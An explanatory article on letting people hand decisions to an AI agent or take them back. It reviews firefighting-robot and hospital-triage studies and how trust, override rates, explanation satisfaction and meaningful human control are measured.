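# Letting people hand decisions to an AI agent or take them back: effects on trust, interventions and ratings of explanations

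## What it means to reassign a decision between a person and an agent

A human-agent team is a group of people and AI agents that pursue a shared goal and divide the work. An agent is an AI system, in software or in a robot, that can make and carry out decisions in the shared task. Some teams settle beforehand which decisions the person makes and which the agent makes. In others, the person can change that division during the work by giving a decision to the agent or taking one back. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies of such teams and found that researchers had concentrated on a few topics, including how teams assign roles, coordinate and delegate.

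In a simulated firefighting task from Delft University of Technology, a robot searches a burning office building for victims while a person supervises it through a chat window with buttons. When the robot finds a critically injured victim, either the robot or the supervisor must decide whether it is too dangerous to send in a firefighter. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), a bachelor's thesis that used the task, reproduces the robot's messages. In one, the robot reports the victim, describes the choice and says "I will make this decision", adding that the supervisor can reallocate the decision to themselves. In another, it asks the supervisor to decide, tells them to take as much time as they need, and offers to make the decision instead. Which message appears depends on how morally weighty the robot estimates the situation to be.

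### Allocation, advice and delegation

This scene involves two decisions, whether a firefighter goes in and who makes that decision. A decision's allocation is its assignment to either the person or the agent, and to reassign a decision is to change its allocation. The supervisor hands a decision over by reassigning it to the robot, and takes one back by reassigning to themselves a decision that the robot had kept.

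A person overrides the agent by replacing its allocation or its decision. Taking a decision back is therefore always an override. Handing a decision over is also an override if the agent had given that decision to the person. For example, a supervisor who returns the question about the firefighter to the robot rejects the robot's allocation. A person can also override the agent without reassigning anything, for instance by correcting the robot's route once and leaving later routes to the robot.

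Giving advice does not reassign a decision. If the robot had recommended sending in the firefighter and then waited, the decision would have been the supervisor's from the start, so neither accepting nor rejecting the recommendation would have reassigned it. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) accordingly lists giving advice, making a decision, allocating it and reallocating it as separate tasks in its catalogue of what people and agents do in a team.

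A person delegates when they let the agent decide without first seeing its answer. A supervisor who leaves the "I will make this decision" message alone is delegating, because the message lists the options without revealing which one the robot will pick. Writers disagree about how much passes to the agent along with the decision. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, include responsibility and accountability in the transfer. They also allow for an AI agent to delegate to a person, which is roughly what the robot does when it asks the supervisor to decide.

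Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, argue that a person has to answer for what a robot does because the robot has no legal position. They ask for meaningful human control, the requirement that people stay able to influence an agent's behaviour and stay responsible for it. On this view, a supervisor who hands over the choice about the firefighter still bears the blame if it turns out badly.

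### Trusting the advice and refusing to delegate

Suppose the supervisor has watched the robot for ten minutes and found it right about the smoke, the temperature and the victims. They would probably follow its recommendation to send in the firefighter. They may still press the button and take over the decision, because a firefighter could die and they think a person should make that call. One participant in an experiment with this robot gave a similar reason for taking a decision back: "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions" (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*). This objection is about which decisions an agent should be allowed to make, so a more accurate robot would not necessarily remove it.

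*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) gives an idea of how common this reserve is when AI answers questions about videos. The researchers recruited 56 people with engineering backgrounds at the Politecnico di Milano. After inspecting each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar video in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate fully. Participants gave the highest trust rating in 64 of the 392 trials, and in those 64 they chose full delegation 27 times and checking 37 times. Trust still mattered a good deal, since the same person leaned further towards delegation on trials where their trust was above their own average. But these choices were about a hypothetical next task, and choosing to check took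 no effort, which probably made checking more attractive than it would be when they were busy. The researchers varied how the system presented its answers and whether some of them contained planted errors, but not whether people could reassign anything.

People seem to draw a similar line between an agent that finds something and an agent that acts on it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose AI agent on several tasks. In one task, the agent sent an email without showing it to them first, and all 20 remarked that it had not asked. In another, with higher stakes, it identified a file, which they could check before using it. Trust was significantly lower after the email task. Lost control may explain only part of this difference, because the tasks also differed in other ways, including that another person reads a sent email and that it cannot be unsent.

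### Four ways to settle who allocates

What a person can reassign depends on who allocated the decision to begin with. There are four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who makes the first allocation | What the person can change during the task | In the firefighting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person allocates everything | The person | Every allocation, in both directions | The robot reports the victim and waits to hear who will decide |
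| The agent allocates and the person may change it | The agent | Every allocation, in both directions | The robot announces who will decide, and the supervisor has a button to change that |
| The two share the choice | Both, by agreement or each for a part | Their own part, or whatever needs their consent | The robot proposes to decide, and the supervisor agrees or proposes otherwise |
| The allocation is fixed | The designer, beforehand | Nothing | The same party always decides about firefighters |

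When the person allocates everything, handing over a decision is part of the job, and there is no agent's allocation to override. When the agent allocates first, its allocation stands unless the person changes it, even if the person is busy or hasn't read the message. A supervisor may therefore take back few decisions because they are content with the allocation or because they lack time, and it is hard to tell which from a log file. Sharing is the least structured of the four arrangements. In a workshop, for example, a worker might assign some jobs to a robot, let it choose its next job when they haven't assigned one, and take over a job it is doing badly.

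A fixed allocation can give the decisions to either the person or the agent, and a hospital simulation by van der Waa and colleagues included both arrangements. Experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor who had to place patients in intensive care, on a ward or at home, with too few beds for all of them. In one design the agent only advised and the nurse made every decision. In another, which the researchers call supervised autonomy, the agent placed every patient, and people could adjust the values it worked from only between sessions. The nurse could not reassign a decision in either design. In a third design, the agent placed the routine patients and left the hard cases to the nurse, such as two patients who both needed the last intensive care bed. Here the nurse could change the allocation. The researchers cautioned that users of this design may feel in control because they can change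 the allocation and yet lack the time to change it well.

Related terms describe a person's position relative to the agent's "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the agent needs their informed approval for everything it does, as with a firefighting robot under remote control. A person is on the loop when the agent acts by itself while they monitor it and step in where necessary. A person is off the loop when the agent acts without any operator. The supervisor with the button is on the loop, but is closer to being in the loop while the robot waits for their answer about a victim.

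### Why trust, interventions and satisfaction can part ways

Researchers mostly judge these arrangements by three outcomes. Trust covers the person's beliefs about whether the agent is reliable and capable (capacity trust) and whether it is ethical and sincere (moral trust). The intervention rate is the number of times the person overrode the agent divided by the number of times they could have. Explanation satisfaction is a questionnaire score for how good and useful the person finds the agent's explanations.

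Trust, overrides and satisfaction with explanations need not rise and fall together. Trust concerns the agent as a whole, an override concerns one decision, and satisfaction concerns the text and chart shown on a screen. A supervisor can think the robot highly competent, take back every decision about a critically injured victim, and find its charts useless. An override also doesn't always mean that the robot made a mistake. Verhagen and colleagues propose counting an override as a hit if the robot failed to recognise a morally sensitive situation, and as a false alarm if the situation was not sensitive.

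Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, compared two versions of a robot's explanations among 40 students, 20 for each version. One version added a description of how the situation would have to differ for the other party to get the decision. Both groups could take decisions back, so only the explanation differed. With the addition, capacity trust was higher (5.82 versus 5.38 on a seven-point scale), but satisfaction with the explanations was lower (3.59 versus 3.89 out of 5). The disagreement rate, which reflects how often participants intervened in the robot's decisions, was also lower (0.016 versus 0.06). Only the difference in capacity trust was statistically significant, and with such small groups the difference in satisfaction may be due to chance. The 2025 firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues gives firmer evidence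 that one of these measures can change without another. Participants overrode the robot's allocations more when it kept more of the decisions, with no detectable change in capacity trust.

### What adding the option changes

The causal question for someone designing such a team is what changes when they add the option to reassign decisions and hold everything else fixed. For trust, let T₁ be a supervisor's trust in the robot when the button is available, and T₀ the same supervisor's trust when it is not. The effect of the option on trust is the average of T₁ − T₀ over all supervisors, including those who never press the button. Nobody can observe both values for one person at the same moment, so an experimenter has to assign people to the two versions at random or give everyone both in varying order. The robot, its first allocations, the victims and the time available should be the same in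 both versions.

The effect of *using* the option is different from the effect of having it, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 100 supervisors all have the button and ten press it. Those ten rate their trust in the robot at 3 out of 7, and the other ninety rate it at 6. The gap doesn't show that taking decisions back lowered trust, because the ten may have distrusted the robot from the beginning. If both groups would have given the same ratings without the button, adding it had no effect on trust. The button can also have an effect on supervisors who never press it, since they may be more willing to let the robot carry on if they know they could stop it.

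Removing the button also complicates the other two outcomes. People can no longer take a decision back, so the intervention rate for take-backs is zero divided by zero. An experimenter can compare only overrides that are possible in both versions, such as cancelling an order the robot has already given, or different forms of the option, such as a button that works in one direction and one that works in both. For explanation satisfaction, the problem is that the offer to reallocate is part of the explanation in the messages that Pandeva reproduces, so removing the option also shortens the text that people rate.

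Most experiments vary something related to the option to reassign decisions, rather than the option itself. All 72 participants in the 2025 firefighting experiment could reassign decisions, but the number of decisions the robot kept and what it explained varied. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, Verhagen (2026) concludes that people prefer more involvement over greater agent autonomy. That conclusion concerns how many decisions people receive and doesn't establish the effect of being able to reassign them.

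*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small study of people assembling Tangram puzzles with a robot, comes closest to a direct test. Participants worked once with voice commands that influenced how the robot divided the work and once without them. Only one participant preferred working without the commands, because they trusted the robot to optimise the collaboration even though they did not understand its reasoning. Among those who preferred the commands, some liked directing the robot and one found it easier to predict. The robot also set the pace when there were no commands, so these preferences may reflect control over the pace as much as control over who did what.

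## How trust, interventions and explanation satisfaction are measured

Researchers measure trust and explanation satisfaction with questionnaires, and count interventions from a log that the software keeps during the task. In Pandeva's thesis, for example, the program recorded every allocation and intervention as participants played through the firefighting task. Participants then rated the robot, followed by its explanations.

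### The trust questionnaire

The firefighting experiments use the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a list of 16 items, nearly all single words. Participants rate how well each item describes the agent, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) divides the items into four groups.

| Score | Group | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
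| Capacity trust | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |

Capacity trust is the mean of its eight ratings, and moral trust is the mean of the other eight. Participants can answer "does not fit" for any item, which excludes it from the mean. Some people find it absurd to call a firefighting robot sincere or insincere, and if they had to answer 0, they would seem to distrust it. However, this option means a score can depend on a single rating. A supervisor who answers "does not fit" for seven moral items and rates "respectable" a 6 has a moral trust of 6, the same as someone who rated all eight items a 6. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, report that people give this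 answer more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items.

Malle and Ullman expected to find two kinds of trust. They gave people 62 words and asked whether each was closer to trusting an agent's capacity or to trusting it not to put them at risk, and the answers fell into four clusters. But when people rate an actual agent, their ratings on different clusters often correlate above 0.5, and statistical analyses typically find only two underlying factors. That gives some support to reporting two scores, as the firefighting studies do.

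It is less certain that the scores track what a robot does in a live task. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested 798 people in 32 conditions to see whether the four groups of items detect different gains and losses of trust. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the scale's developers validated it with sentences describing a robot's behaviour, and that it may work less well when people interact with a robot. The expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) found no validity test in the scale's 2021 publication, and Malle and Ullman themselves call for more validation. A difference in moral trust between two versions of an agent therefore shows that people rated the two differently, but we don't know how large a difference would matter in a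 real fire.

### The explanation satisfaction scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, define explanation satisfaction as the extent to which users feel they understand a system well enough. Their scale has seven statements, which people rate from 1 to 5 after using the system. Three of these are that the explanation "has sufficient detail", that it "is useful to my goals", and that it shows how accurate the system is. The paper also includes a very similar yes/no checklist that other researchers can use to judge an explanation out of context. An explanation that passes the checklist could still get low ratings from supervisors who had to read it during a fire.

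*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier version of the work, found that people answered the scale's statements consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 (a measure of internal consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1). Only eight volunteers took part in its test of whether scores on the scale differ between good and bad explanations.

Hoffman and colleagues warn that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is patchy or wrong. The seven statements also don't cover who should decide, which is a problem when people can reassign decisions. A supervisor may understand how the robot calculated that a situation was not morally weighty, give the explanation the top rating, and still not know whether to take the decision back. The eight-statement version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) comes closer, since it includes a statement about being able to judge when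 to trust the model. But that statement also makes trust part of the satisfaction score, so any correlation between trust and satisfaction may come partly from the wording.

### Trust is an attitude and an override is an act

A trust score measures a person's attitude to the agent, but whether they override it also depends on the stakes, the time available and the alternatives. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly distinguish trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which people show case by case when they accept or reject its advice. They point out that someone may distrust a system but still have to rely on it.

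*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with how much they depended on it, and found that the average correlation was quite low. In the student interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), one comment about AI was "It's terrible at math", but another was that there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

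*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted how much people intended to rely on a system, but it notes that neither a high nor a low trust score can establish good judgement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites warnings against treating people's observed dependence on a system as a measure of its trustworthiness.

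In the 2025 firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues collected trust ratings immediately after each task, when participants had finished overriding the agent, so the ratings cannot show whether distrust came before or after the overrides. Collecting ratings at several points would help, and Malle and Ullman have found that a ten-item short form of their newer 20-item scale works well for repeated ratings.

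### Counting overrides

Suppose an agent allocates 20 decisions, keeping 14 and giving 6 to the person. The person takes back 3 of the 14 and hands 1 of the 6 to the agent, which makes 4 overrides.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | allocations left unchanged ÷ all allocations | 16/20 = 80% |
| Override rate | overrides ÷ all allocations | 4/20 = 20% |
| Take-back rate | take-backs ÷ decisions the agent kept | 3/14 ≈ 21% |
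| Hand-over rate | hand-overs ÷ decisions the agent gave to the person | 1/6 ≈ 17% |

The 2025 experiment used the agreement rate, which counts overrides in both directions. Pandeva defines the disagreement rate as the number of times participants disagreed with the robot and allocated the decision to themselves, which excludes hand-overs, without specifying a denominator. In the example, the rate would be 15% if the 3 take-backs are divided by all 20 allocations, or 21% if divided by the 14 decisions that the agent kept. Two studies can therefore report different disagreement rates for identical behaviour.

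These logs also miss any disagreement that the person didn't act on, so Verhagen and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they agreed with most of the agent's allocations and whether they felt comfortable with them.

The override rate combines two kinds of behaviour, and the mix depends on the agent. Let *a* be the share of decisions that the agent keeps, *t* the take-back rate and *h* the hand-over rate. Out of *N* decisions, the agent keeps *aN*, and the person takes back *t* of those, which is *atN* overrides. The agent gives the remaining (1 − *a*)*N* to the person, who hands over *h* of them, adding (1 − *a*)*hN*. Dividing the total by *N* gives

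override rate = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*h*

In the example this is 0.7 × 3/14 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, as before.

Suppose a person always takes back 20% of the decisions an agent keeps (*t*) and hands over 3% of those it gives them (*h*). These rates are invented, but the 2025 experiment did have one agent that kept about 81% of the decisions and another that kept about 29%. The person would override the first agent 0.81 × 0.20 + 0.19 × 0.03 ≈ 17% of the time, and the second 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.71 × 0.03 ≈ 8%. The first rate is roughly double the second, even though the person's attitude is the same, because the first agent keeps more decisions and the person overrides those more often. Whenever *t* is larger than *h*, an agent that keeps more decisions will look less acceptable on this measure.

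Reporting take-backs and hand-overs separately removes this problem, but the take-back rate can still change even if the person's standard for taking decisions back does not. The firefighting agents predict each situation's moral sensitivity, a score from 0 to 6 for how morally weighty it is, and give the decision to the person if the score is above a set threshold. A supervisor might take back every decision that scores 4.2 or more and leave the rest. An agent with a threshold of 3.5 never keeps such a decision, so the supervisor's take-back rate is zero. If the threshold is 5.0, the agent keeps decisions that score between 4.2 and 5.0, and the same supervisor takes them back. It is fairer to compare take-backs within narrow bands of moral sensitivity, and the 2025 experiment includes this analysis.

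### What a low override rate can mean

A low override rate can result from too much trust, too little attention, a lack of time or a good agent, and the log looks the same in every case. Participants who received no additional explanation took back fewer decisions than expected. Verhagen and colleagues suggested that they may have understood too little to intervene with confidence, or may have overtrusted the agents.

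One way to distinguish a good agent from a passive supervisor is to check which decisions the person should have taken back. In their 2024 article on meaningful human control, Verhagen and colleagues use signal detection theory to count hits (necessary take-backs), false alarms (unnecessary take-backs) and misses (morally sensitive decisions that the robot wrongly kept and the person left with it). The hit rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and misses, and the true discovery rate is hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms.

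Suppose 4 of the 14 decisions that the robot kept should have gone to a person. One supervisor takes back 3 of those 4 and nothing else. Another takes back 1 of the 4, plus 2 that the robot was right to keep. Both have a take-back rate of 3/14, but the first has a hit rate of 75% and a true discovery rate of 100%, while the second has a hit rate of 25% and a true discovery rate of 33%. A supervisor who takes back nothing has a hit rate of zero. If the robot had made no such mistakes, taking back nothing would have been correct, and the hit rate would be undefined.

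It is hard to say which situations are morally sensitive enough to need a person. For the 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues asked 54 people how comfortable they would be with the robot making various decisions. They set the benchmark at a moral sensitivity of 4.2, where a regression line through the answers crossed from comfort to discomfort. With the agent whose threshold was 5.0, participants behaved correctly if they left it the decisions below 4.2, took back those from 4.2 to 5.0, and kept those above 5.0.

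With the agent whose threshold was 3.5, every override counted as inefficient. A participant who ignored this agent's allocations would have scored perfectly, so a perfect score with this agent could reflect either satisfaction with the allocations or inattention. The scoring is also stricter than the benchmark implies, because handing this agent a decision that scored 3.8 counted against the participant even though the average respondent would have been comfortable with the agent making it.

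Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that 4.2 is subjective and that no absolute truth exists about when a person should decide. Because the value describes average comfort, a participant who is uneasy at 3.5 and acts on that unease scores lower. The benchmark also applies to the same predictions that the agents used to allocate decisions, so a supervisor who noticed something important that a prediction left out would get no credit for it.

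### Turning meaningful human control into a score

In the 2024 article, Verhagen and colleagues report an online focus group of about 90 minutes on how to measure meaningful human control in a team with a firefighting robot. The five participants, all experts on the subject, were two computer scientists, an engineer, a lawyer and a human factors researcher. They responded to six deliberately provocative statements, such as the claim that only subjective measures are adequate. The participants did not work with a robot and the researchers did not manipulate any variables, so the findings are informed opinions about measurement.

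All five experts saw misses by an overloaded operator as a sign that control was lacking, because the system gave the operator more than a person could reasonably do. They also agreed that it matters why an operator failed to notice that a situation was morally sensitive. An operator who had no means of noticing should not be held responsible. Two experts thought the hit rate was important and the true discovery rate much less important, since an unnecessary intervention at least keeps the person aware and responsible. This argument has a limit, because a supervisor who takes back every decision has a perfect hit rate but no time for other work. The 2025 scoring penalised unnecessary take-backs.

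Most of the experts also saw value in the cascade approach, a scoring method that researchers had applied to automated driving. It measures whether what a system does can be traced to a person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it. An evaluator scores four aspects in order: the exertion of operational control, the person's involvement, their ability to understand and interact with the system, and their understanding of their moral responsibility. The evaluator carries the lowest score so far forward at each step, so the final score equals that of the weakest aspect. The reasoning is that an operator who cannot intervene is not in control, however much they know.

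The experts advised against relying on the final score alone. In the article's example, an overloaded operator has running scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator may have only one problem, a lack of capacity to interact with the robot, which also lowers the last score. The inexperienced operator may be weak at understanding the robot, interacting with it and grasping their own responsibility, so the overloaded operator's lower score could be easier to raise. The experts also opposed setting a pass mark and preferred to aim for the highest possible score.

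For the 2025 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues turned the four aspects into five components by scoring understanding and interaction separately.

| Component | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Exertion of operational control | Seven questions, for example on time pressure and discomfort with decisions |
| Involvement | A quiz about the situation, for example how many victims were already safe |
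| Understanding of the agent | A quiz about the agent, for example when it gives a decision to the person |
| Interaction with the agent | Logged overrides, scored against the 4.2 benchmark |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two questions on how responsible the participant and the agent are for bad outcomes |

The control score is the lowest of five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A participant with 0.70, 0.75, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.80 gets a control score of 0.50 because of the third component, the quiz about the agent. Intervening flawlessly would raise this person's fourth component to 1, but the control score would stay at 0.50.

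Taking the minimum assumes that 0.50 means the same on every component, which is doubtful. A harder quiz would lower the control score even if people had just as much control. The quiz about the agent had only eight questions per task, so one more correct answer would raise this participant's quiz score from 0.50 to 0.625. This quiz also set the final score more often than any other component in the experiment. A study of how a reassign button affects control would need to report all five components, because the button could greatly improve how people intervene without changing the minimum.

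## How an agent allocates decisions and lets the person change the allocation

The firefighting agent in the 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues goes through the same steps for every decision.

1. The agent recognises that someone has to make a decision, for example because it has found a critically injured victim.
2. It predicts how morally sensitive the decision is from features of the fire, such as the temperature.
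3. It compares this prediction with its allocation threshold and either gives the decision to the supervisor or keeps it.
4. It sends a message that describes the situation and the options, announces the allocation and gives the predicted moral sensitivity.
5. The supervisor leaves the allocation alone or presses a button to reassign the decision.
6. Whoever now has the decision makes it, and the agent goes back to its work in the building.

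Some versions of the agent add a picture to the message. One picture shows how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The agent calculates this with SHAP, a method that divides the difference between the actual prediction and an average prediction among the features. Another picture lists possible good and bad consequences of both options. The researchers wrote these consequences by hand before the study.

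The agent uses the predicted moral sensitivity only to determine who decides. When the agent keeps a decision, it chooses between the options using fixed rules that follow firefighting guidelines. In the simulation, firefighters turn back if sent into conditions that are too dangerous, which limits the harm from a bad choice.

### Team design patterns

A designer could divide these steps differently, for instance by relying on the supervisor to notice which decisions are morally sensitive. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes four such divisions as team design patterns. These are general descriptions of how people and agents share a type of work, including what it requires of each of them and what can go wrong. Each pattern includes a drawing of people and agents lifting blocks that represent tasks.

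One of these tasks is moral supervision, which means recognising that a situation is morally sensitive and judging whether it is sensitive enough to need a moral decision. The patterns differ in who does this and who then makes the moral decision.

| Pattern | Who does the moral supervision | Who makes the moral decisions | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The person, who also follows the rest of the agent's work | The person | The person may have too much to watch, or so little that their attention drifts |
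| Supported moral decision-making | The person | The person, after the agent explains the situation | The explanation may bias the person |
| Coactive moral decision-making | The agent, while the person does other things | The person and the agent together | Bringing the person up to date may take too long |
| Autonomous moral decision-making | The agent | The agent, using values it got from people beforehand | The researchers thought nobody could build it well in 2020 |

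Suppose one operator is responsible for several surveillance drones and wants to make every decision about profiling a passer-by, because profiling invades privacy. If the operator has to spot when these decisions arise, they will fall behind as the number of drones grows, and the drones will make some of the decisions by default. If the drones spot the decisions, as in the coactive pattern, the operator can do other work. But the operator cannot intervene in a drone's work under this pattern, so a sensitive decision that the drone fails to recognise never reaches the operator.

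Dynamic task allocation deals with this problem. Van der Waa and colleagues used it in their 2021 hospital design, which let people change the agent's allocations. Being able to reassign decisions lets people step in when the agent misjudges one. It also brings back some of the work that the agent was meant to remove, because people can only catch a misjudged decision by monitoring the ones the agent kept.

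Verhagen and colleagues adapted this pattern to firefighting in their 2024 article. Firefighters steer most of today's firefighting robots by remote control, and a robot that made the routine decisions would reduce their workload. The adapted pattern requires the robot's explanations to make operators more aware of the moral side of a situation without biasing their decisions.

### A first test with health care professionals

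The 2021 study used the hospital simulation with too few beds. Seven health care professionals each placed 16 patients alone, then 16 more in each of the three designs: advice, allocation by the agent, and supervised autonomy. One person missed the allocation design because of a technical problem. The designs varied both how much the agent decided and whether people could reassign patients, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the option to reassign. Everyone also used the designs in the same order. The evidence is mainly what people said while working and in interviews afterwards.

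The allocating agent gave each patient a score for how much care they should get. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1. Before the round, the professional had answered four questions about whether a patient's age, profession, gender and family situation should affect priority, and each answer could add or subtract 0.25 points. A score of at least 2.5 meant intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 meant a ward bed, and anything lower meant home. The agent assigned patients to the professional when two had the same score and only one bed was available.

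This agent treated a decision as moral only if there was a tie, which is a rather narrow test. A patient with severe symptoms starts with 3 points, but if their age, job, gender and family all count against them, their score falls to 2 and they go to the ward. Because there is no tie, the agent would treat this decision as routine and make it itself, even though the patient missed out on an intensive care bed because of those four characteristics.

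All the experts who used the allocation design liked being able to overrule the agent's allocation and said it added to their sense of control. But most struggled to keep an overview. The agent's placements used up beds that they might have wanted for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well. Two experts had noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it, so they were happy to rely on it and did not feel this pressure.

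The experts felt in control when the agent only advised them, but not when it decided everything, even though it worked from their own answers and some of them thought it followed those answers. Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that people feel in control when they quickly see the effects of what they do. The experts also seem to have liked the advice design best, although the paper's counts of how many preferred it range from three of the seven to all of them.

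The experts hardly used the agents' explanations during the task, mainly because of time pressure, since patients got worse while they waited. One expert complained that "all that text took too much time to read", and several suggested pictures instead. Another ignored the explanations because they assumed that the agent's advice represented the opinion of other doctors. The researchers suspected that some experts trusted the agents too much to bother checking, even though one purpose of the explanations was to prevent such overtrust. Experts were most likely to ask for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their own first choice, and in hindsight they all found the explanations useful.

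Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 people who had no medical background, this time randomizing the order of the three designs. Participants complied with the triage guidelines most often when they and the agent divided the patients, but the researchers detected no difference between the designs in how much control people felt. One weakness of the compliance scores is that a single ambulance nurse judged the possible placements without knowing how many beds were free. As in 2021, the designs differed in much more than the option to reassign.

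### Predicting moral sensitivity in a fire

The firefighting agent uses a broader test for moral decisions than a tie between two patients. Verhagen and colleagues had expert firefighters from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade choose the four features they considered most important for each of four decisions. The researchers later dropped one feature, how long the fire had been burning, because it did not significantly predict people's ratings, which left three features for each decision.

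| Decision | When it comes up | Features in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching for victims, or switch to fighting the fire | Four times, 20 game minutes apart | Victims, resistance to collapse, whether anyone has located the fire source |
| Put out the fire first, or evacuate first | When the agent finds mildly injured victims in a burning office | Number of victims, speed of the smoke, whether anyone has located the fire source |
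| Send in firefighters to locate the fire source | Once, after 30 game minutes | Victims, resistance to collapse, temperature |
| Send in firefighters to rescue a victim | When the agent finds a critically injured victim | Resistance to collapse, temperature, distance between the victim and the fire source |

The researchers then wrote two versions of each decision, with different values for some of the features, and asked 54 people to rate how morally sensitive each version was from 0 to 6. Respondents also said which changes to the features would have made their rating clearly higher or lower. The survey produced 1,153 data points, or about 21 per person. Each person rated at most eight written situations, so many of the data points probably come from the changes respondents proposed. Finally, the researchers fitted a linear regression for each decision, an equation that adds up a fixed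 contribution from each feature.

### Where the thresholds came from

The 4.2 benchmark comes from the same survey, in which people rated how comfortable they were with the robot making decisions, on a scale from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Average comfort fell to zero at 4.2, so an agent with that threshold would keep the decisions that the average respondent was comfortable with it making and give the rest to the supervisor.

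Neither agent in the experiment used this threshold. The researchers wanted to compare a less autonomous agent with a more autonomous one, so they treated 4.2 as the appropriate value and set one threshold below it and one above. They chose 3.5 and 5.0 because these are about equally far from 4.2 and are easy to grasp as a half and a whole number. They don't propose either as the right threshold.

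The answers may also depend on the wording of the question, which asked about the robot making the decision and did not mention that a supervisor could take it back. People might accept a higher threshold if they knew that someone could step in, or a lower one if they doubted that anyone would. The survey did not test this, because it did not vary whether the question mentioned a supervisor.

### A rescue decision worked through

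For the decision about sending in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim, the equation is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted moral sensitivity. R is the resistance to collapse, the number of minutes the building can keep burning before it collapses, which counts down from 150 during the task. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the fire source and 0 if the victim is far from it.

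Suppose the agent finds a victim when 50 minutes of resistance are left, the temperature is high and the distance is large. Then T and D are both 0, and M = 6.47 − 0.050 × 50 = 3.97. The less autonomous agent gives the decision to the supervisor because M is above 3.5, while the more autonomous agent keeps the decision because M is below 5.0.

| Resistance left | Temperature | Distance | M | Agent with threshold 3.5 | Agent with threshold 5.0 |
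|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | High | Large | 3.97 | Gives it to the supervisor | Keeps it |
| 50 minutes | High | Small | 3.49 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 50 minutes | Low | Large | 2.06 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| 20 minutes | High | Large | 5.47 | Gives it to the supervisor | Gives it to the supervisor |
| 20 minutes | Low | Large | 3.56 | Gives it to the supervisor | Keeps it |

With a high temperature and a large distance, M rises above 3.5 when about 59 minutes are left and above 5.0 when about 29 minutes are left. The two agents therefore allocate the same rescue differently for about 30 game minutes (three minutes in real time). When the temperature is below the safety threshold, M cannot exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous agent keeps every rescue decision.

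M is lower when the victim is close to the fire. M measures moral sensitivity, which is different from danger, and respondents may have thought the right choice was more obvious when the fire was close. The researchers do not explain the result.

### Where the loop can break

The equation may predict poorly. Both written versions of the rescue decision gave the resistance to collapse as 30 minutes, so the equation's estimate of the effect of resistance must depend on the changes that respondents proposed. The equation also gives values outside the scale early in the task. For example, M is about −1.9 with 130 minutes left, a low temperature and a large distance. This error doesn't change who decides, since both agents would keep the decision anyway.

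In the equation for choosing between searching and fighting the fire, one victim known to be in the building is enough to bring M slightly above 5.0, whereas an unknown number of victims gives an M between about 4.1 and 4.8. The more autonomous agent therefore gives the supervisor this decision when someone is known to be inside and keeps it when the number of victims is unknown, although a supervisor could reasonably want the opposite.

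A supervisor can correct such a mistake with the button, but the agent's message may not help them notice it. A chart of feature contributions covers only the features in the equation. For example, the game shows whether a victim is old or young, but the rescue equation does not include age, so the chart would not alert a supervisor who thought age mattered.

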